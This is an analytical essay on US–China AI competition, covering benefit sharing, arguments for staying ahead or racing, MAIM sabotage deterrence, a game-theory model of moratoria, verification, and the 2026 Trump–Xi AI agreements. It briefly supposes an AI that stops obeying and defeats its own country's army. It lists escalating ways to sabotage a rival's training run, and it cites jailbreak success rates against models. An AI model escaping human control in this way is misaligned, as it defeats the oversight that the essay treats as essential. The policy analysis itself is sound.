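One solution is to give countries something that the giver cannot take back, such as their own chips and a copy of the model. These countries would not have to trust anyone to keep sending money, but they could also use the chips and model to build weapons or start a rival project. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities, and that powerful states could use it to coerce weaker ones. Access that the giver can withdraw is safer for the giver but also better suited to coercion.

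Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* that the rivalry between the United States and China influences which countries get which benefits from AI. Countries that matter to the competition can expect better offers than equally poor countries that don't.

### A generous state that keeps all the control

Imagine a dominant state that ends poverty by paying every person on Earth a good income, and that also provides everyone with excellent medical care. It alone controls advanced AI and the weapons that AI makes possible, and it forbids other countries to build their own.

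If one state's dominance brought poor countries more medicine but left them with less bargaining power, most poor people would still be much better off, and income inequality might well fall. A parent whose child would otherwise die of malaria has good reason to prefer the medicine. Many governments already have little power to refuse richer states' terms, and some use the power they have badly.

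But the inequality of power would be complete, and by definition entrenched. Everyone's income would depend on the goodwill of every future ruler of the dominant state. If there were a 2% chance each year that a ruler would end the payments, the payments would have only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. A ruler could also attach conditions, such as handing over exiled critics, and the recipients would have no way to object.

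One state's dominance would almost certainly entrench inequality of power, because the state could not give other countries a real ability to refuse its demands without giving up some of its dominance. Whether it would also entrench income inequality is uncertain, since a dominant state could share its wealth and remain dominant.

### American, Chinese and two-power worlds

For a poor country, having two suppliers instead of one would probably matter more than whether the dominant state was the US or China. Both countries now make attractive offers partly because they are competing. China gives away strong models while its companies are behind and want users. It would have less reason to be generous if it won, and it has already drafted rules that would let it restrict some AI exports.

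American and Chinese dominance would still differ. An American government has to win elections, and voters can push it towards generosity or away from it. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency. The Chinese government does not face elections, so its policy might be steadier, but its citizens would have less chance of changing it. People living under authoritarian governments might have more to fear from Chinese dominance, since China has sold surveillance technology to some of those governments. If a small group seized power in Washington, however, much of this difference would disappear.

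When there are two suppliers, a government that dislikes one's offer can threaten to take the other's. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union paid for much of it instead. If one state had been dominant, Egypt would have had no other supplier to turn to after a refusal.

Countries may find it harder to play AI suppliers off against each other. The World Bank warns that chips, cloud services and models from different countries may not work well together and may come with conflicting rules. Some countries also have little choice of supplier. Developing countries in Latin America send about 45% of their exports to the United States, which could punish them through trade for choosing Chinese AI, even without restricting their access to American AI. Rivalry between great powers can also be terrible for the countries they compete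 over. In Angola, the superpowers armed opposite sides of a civil war that continued for more than a decade after the Cold War ended.

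## The case for staying ahead of China and the case against racing

An American can doubt that any state will dominate the world through AI and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. Staying ahead also differs from racing. A leader can protect its lead by slowing its rival down, for example with export controls, whereas a state that races builds as fast as it can for fear that its rival will finish first. Anthropic, which makes the best-known case for a lead, mostly wants to slow China down. The main arguments against racing concern the dangers of building superintelligence in a hurry, so someone could accept both those arguments and the case for a lead.

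### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper *2028* that the political systems that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it everywhere. It expects AI to transform the world by 2028 and does not want the Chinese Communist Party to write those rules. The company thinks the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line at which one side wins for good.

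In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, Washington tightens its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead still growing. Democracies use the time to agree on rules, repair their software and win customers abroad. Other countries want to join the side with the better AI, and Washington can bargain with Beijing over trade and AI safety from a position of strength.

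In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies and the PLA adopt them faster than Americans adopt theirs, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. American models are still slightly better, but Anthropic considers such a close contest a bad outcome.

One reason to stay well ahead is safety. If a rival is only weeks or months behind, a company may release a new model before testing it properly, and a government may decide against regulation for fear of falling behind. According to Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. If American laboratories stopped for six months to fix a dangerous flaw, they would be one month ahead afterwards given China's average lag of seven months, compared with a year ahead if they had started with an 18-month lead.

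This is a good reason to want a lead, but it does not show that anyone would use one to improve safety. American companies also compete with one another, so a company that slowed down could lose ground to a domestic rival even if China were behind. The government could make all of them slow down together. But in September 2026 Donald Trump estimated that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and told the same reporters that it would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By his estimate, the United States already had the kind of lead that Anthropic recommends.

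Anthropic also offers evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. By 2025, only three of the 13 leading laboratories in China had published any results from safety tests. When the US government's testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Some Chinese models are therefore easier to misuse. But a longer American lead would not necessarily make Chinese laboratories more careful, since a company that is falling behind may have more reason to skip tests.

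### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and close other loopholes in the export controls, make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and promote American AI abroad. These measures would help Anthropic's business by weakening its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from copying and bringing in customers. American labs might also find it easier to get Nvidia's chips if fewer went to China. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since the controls reduce its sales.

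The Chinese sources have interests at stake too. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the impact of American chips "huge, really huge", and observes that most of the people in China who call the export controls futile are officials or work for state media. But cloud executives, officials and state media all have reason to say whatever might get the controls lifted.

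Companies can also use the fear of China to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but it never became law. Abiri argues that leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those percentages understate the American lead, but even a seven-month lead is short compared with a ten-year ban.

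Anthropic and Abiri agree that fear of a close rival makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would deal with this by extending the US lead over China, while Abiri would have governments regulate anyway.

### Ding's replies

Jeffrey Ding answered Anthropic in ChinAI about two weeks later. He objected that the company offers only two futures, one in which democracies lead and one in which authoritarian AI spreads around the world, when there are many others. For instance, China could keep pace without making other countries more repressive, or the United States could be far ahead and misuse AI itself.

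Ding also doubts that the world's AI will divide neatly into American and Chinese systems. Perplexity, an American search company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship.

Ding sees technological determinism in Anthropic's reasoning, the belief that a technology brings a particular kind of politics with it. Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think Chinese internet technology is equally unlikely to make governments repressive if they have not already chosen to be. The data on surveillance exports mostly support him, since the governments that bought Chinese systems during unrest were probably becoming more repressive anyway. But Anthropic could accept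 this and still worry about people who already live under authoritarian governments, because their rulers might become much harder to remove.

Ding also mocks Anthropic's timetable. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company now talks about 2028. The dates are technically compatible, because Anthropic expects the technology to have arrived by 2028. AI has also improved very quickly since Ding wrote, so short timetables are harder to dismiss now. But his argument that armies and economies adopt technology slowly does not depend on when the technology is invented.

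Ding's most important doubt is whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams race to build AI. In the model, when each team knows only its own progress, adding teams makes a disaster more likely if ability has little effect on who wins, but can make it less likely if ability has a large effect. Ding thinks researchers should study the question more closely.

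Chips could one day help verify an agreement on AI by showing how their owners use them, and Ding also points out that tighter chip controls would make it harder to get China to cooperate on this. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge the drawback.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the beliefs of people who want the United States to race are true. These beliefs are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, that governments understand this, and that governments care most about their own survival.

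If Chinese leaders believed that American ASI would leave them defenceless, they would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, because waiting would be no safer. They might use hackers or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing:

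- **China does not realise how important ASI is.** Then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- **The United States hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because other countries can observe data centres, power use and the movements of researchers.
- **China expects to win.** Then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem either. If Chinese spies can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, but stopping them gives China more reason to attack.

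Governments do not always attack to stop a rival from gaining a powerful weapon. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. China could not use that bomb to disarm the United States, though, whereas a state that builds superintelligence is supposed to be able to disarm its rivals.

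Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI able to defeat every army in the world could defeat its own country's army if it stopped obeying. They do not estimate how likely this is, but they think it is more likely if the assumptions behind racing are correct. ASI would be decisive only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and at that speed its developers would have little time to check whether their methods for controlling weaker AI still worked.

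This part of the argument is less convincing if the military advantage comes from weapons that the AI designs, because a country might then win without letting the AI control a weapon. But its engineers would still have to trust designs they might not fully understand.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. An American government that provoked China into a race and then lost would be worse off than if neither country had raced.

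They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary computing. But they think a race could lead to war by accident. Governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so two of them could enter a crisis over Taiwan with each believing it was stronger. A government that felt it was falling behind might also hand some decisions about nuclear weapons to machines.

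On losing control, Rendall and colleagues argue that it is quicker and easier to build AI without worrying about safety, so a race favours whoever takes the least care. Having many competitors makes this worse. Suppose five projects each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

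Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share what it learns about controlling AI, even with China and even if it gets nothing in return. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States shared similar information during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

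Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but they do not expect a voluntary moratorium to work either. They think countries will stop one another from building superintelligence first by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and believe it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

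A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could take increasingly aggressive steps:

1. Spy on the developers to find out what they are building.
2. Use insiders or hackers to spoil the training secretly, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply openly, through cyberattacks.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power stations.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

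The target would have trouble defending itself. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect governments to hold back from a bid for dominance, knowing that a rival would wreck it. They recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

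MAIM can work without a treaty, but it depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it is computing. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, so it might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

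It is also hard to say which projects are dangerous enough to attack. Exploding a nuclear weapon is a clear threshold, but companies automate their research gradually, and each step looks like normal business. AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. If China decided that this speedup did not justify sabotage, it would have to decide how large a speedup would, and if it waited until it was certain, it might act too late.

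Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that leave few traces, since training runs often go wrong anyway and the victim may not suspect anything. But a secret attack does not deter anyone, because the victim would blame its own engineers and try again. If the victim did recognise the attack, it might retaliate, and the conflict could escalate between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Sabotage would also mostly delay a project rather than end it, because developers can keep copies of their work and start again.

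For now, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would restrain the United States more than China, because American projects are ahead. A president who accepted it would give Beijing a veto over American AI, but rejecting it might not prevent sabotage.

### When a moratorium is in each state's own interest

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to fail because each government would fear that the other was cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a selfish state would still pause. Two of the researchers have links to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics.

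In their game, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its ASI, a figure the team chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. If a state that paused wins, there is no such chance. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose ASI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If anyone loses control, both states suffer a cost C. The expected payoff for each state is

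P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own ASI would be safe and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Both are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on how uncertain the technology is, and with the lowest uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races beats one that pauses 82% of the time. Their formula then gives a state these payoffs:

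| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| **This state races** | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

The best choice depends on C. Losing safely is worth 0 here, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing safely, relative to how much better winning would be.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
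|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| C = 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do the same as the rival |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both paused, but each gains by racing. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to pause as long as the other does. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races, because the added danger of racing outweighs the benefit.

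A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. So people who doubt that superintelligence would be militarily decisive have less reason to think a race is inevitable.

The model gives some support to Ding's doubts about a large lead. In the model, a lead makes the leader more willing to be careful, as Anthropic hopes, but it also gives the follower more reason to risk racing. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would join a pause if C were above 0.4, but the follower would join only if C were above 2.8. If C were 2, two equal states could keep a pause, but in the unequal pair the follower would race and the leader would race in response.

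Some of the model's assumptions are hard to accept. A "pause" in this game makes building ASI perfectly safe rather than stopping it, and one of the two states still wins, which is why pausing together is worth 0.5. Under a real moratorium neither state would have ASI, and governments might value that more or less than an even chance of winning. The model also leaves out the option of continuing more slowly and assumes that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

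Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are starting to take the harm a catastrophe would do more seriously. They cite open letters from scientists, the government safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Most of this evidence is about scientists and the Western public, and the evidence from the US and Chinese governments, which matter most, is less encouraging. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Chinese officials write about AI escaping human control, but they have not proposed slowing down.

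### What verification would need

In a trust dilemma, a state has to judge whether its rival is pausing, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be. With the payoffs above and C at 5, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will too. If C is 2, that chance has to be at least 79%. Verification can therefore be far from perfect if both governments are very frightened, but it has to be good if they are only a little worried.

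In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the American government thinks that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. The government also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad. It therefore chooses to build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10% would reverse that choice, even if China might still cheat.

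Arms control often fails because of inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying often see enough to threaten its security. Inspection is easier if the forbidden technology looks different from civilian technology and the country's army and economy do not already depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on ASI would meet both conditions, because a project to build ASI would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no country relies on ASI yet. Governments could also keep the chips they use for military work away from the sites that inspectors visit.

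It is now harder to tell an ASI project from ordinary business than Katzke and Futerman expected in 2024, because the leading laboratories use the same kinds of chips for both. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. A workable agreement would probably need at least four things:

- a definition of the forbidden work, such as training runs above a certain size or research that AI carries out by itself
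- a count of both countries' chips, including smuggled ones and those that companies rent abroad
- a way to check what the chips are computing without giving away the model
- an agreed response if somebody cheats.

Counting the chips would be difficult, because Chinese companies make their own and smugglers bring in others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking compliance with AI inspectors, which could read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping to the agreement. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors, and each would probably distrust one built by the other. The limits would also have to become stricter over time, since better algorithms will let people do the same work with fewer chips.

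Katzke and Futerman think the main obstacle is political rather than technical. They may be right about detecting a huge secret project, but checking how a company uses chips it is allowed to own looks much harder.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year. In May they met in Beijing and agreed to create boards for trade and investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Their governments were also considering formal talks on AI that spring. Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had talked about AI agents that behave uncontrollably and about cyberattacks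 by non-state groups.

After the Washington summit, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry issued a separate one-page statement saying the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

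The dialogue's name is misleading. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and his officials now use the term for AI in general. The two governments have therefore agreed to talk about AI, but not necessarily about systems far more intelligent than people.

The news site Arab48 noted that the fact sheet left out how the incident channel would work, who would run it and which incidents would count. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. At the White House, however, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

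In November, Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech covered by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other quickly about serious incidents. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

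Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. That could include military decisions but does not mention them.

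No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds counts as involved.

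The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power station by mistake, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel would matter even more if both countries were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. But nothing the two governments have announced limits how either trains AI or gives inspectors access to a data centre.

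The United States has meanwhile kept trying to extend its lead. It restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is close to Anthropic's recommendation to talk to China while keeping the lead. The new restrictions did not stop Xi from meeting Trump, so they have not ruled out cooperation. But China has not yet been asked for a major concession, such as letting inspectors examine its chips, and such a request would be a better test of Ding's warning. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
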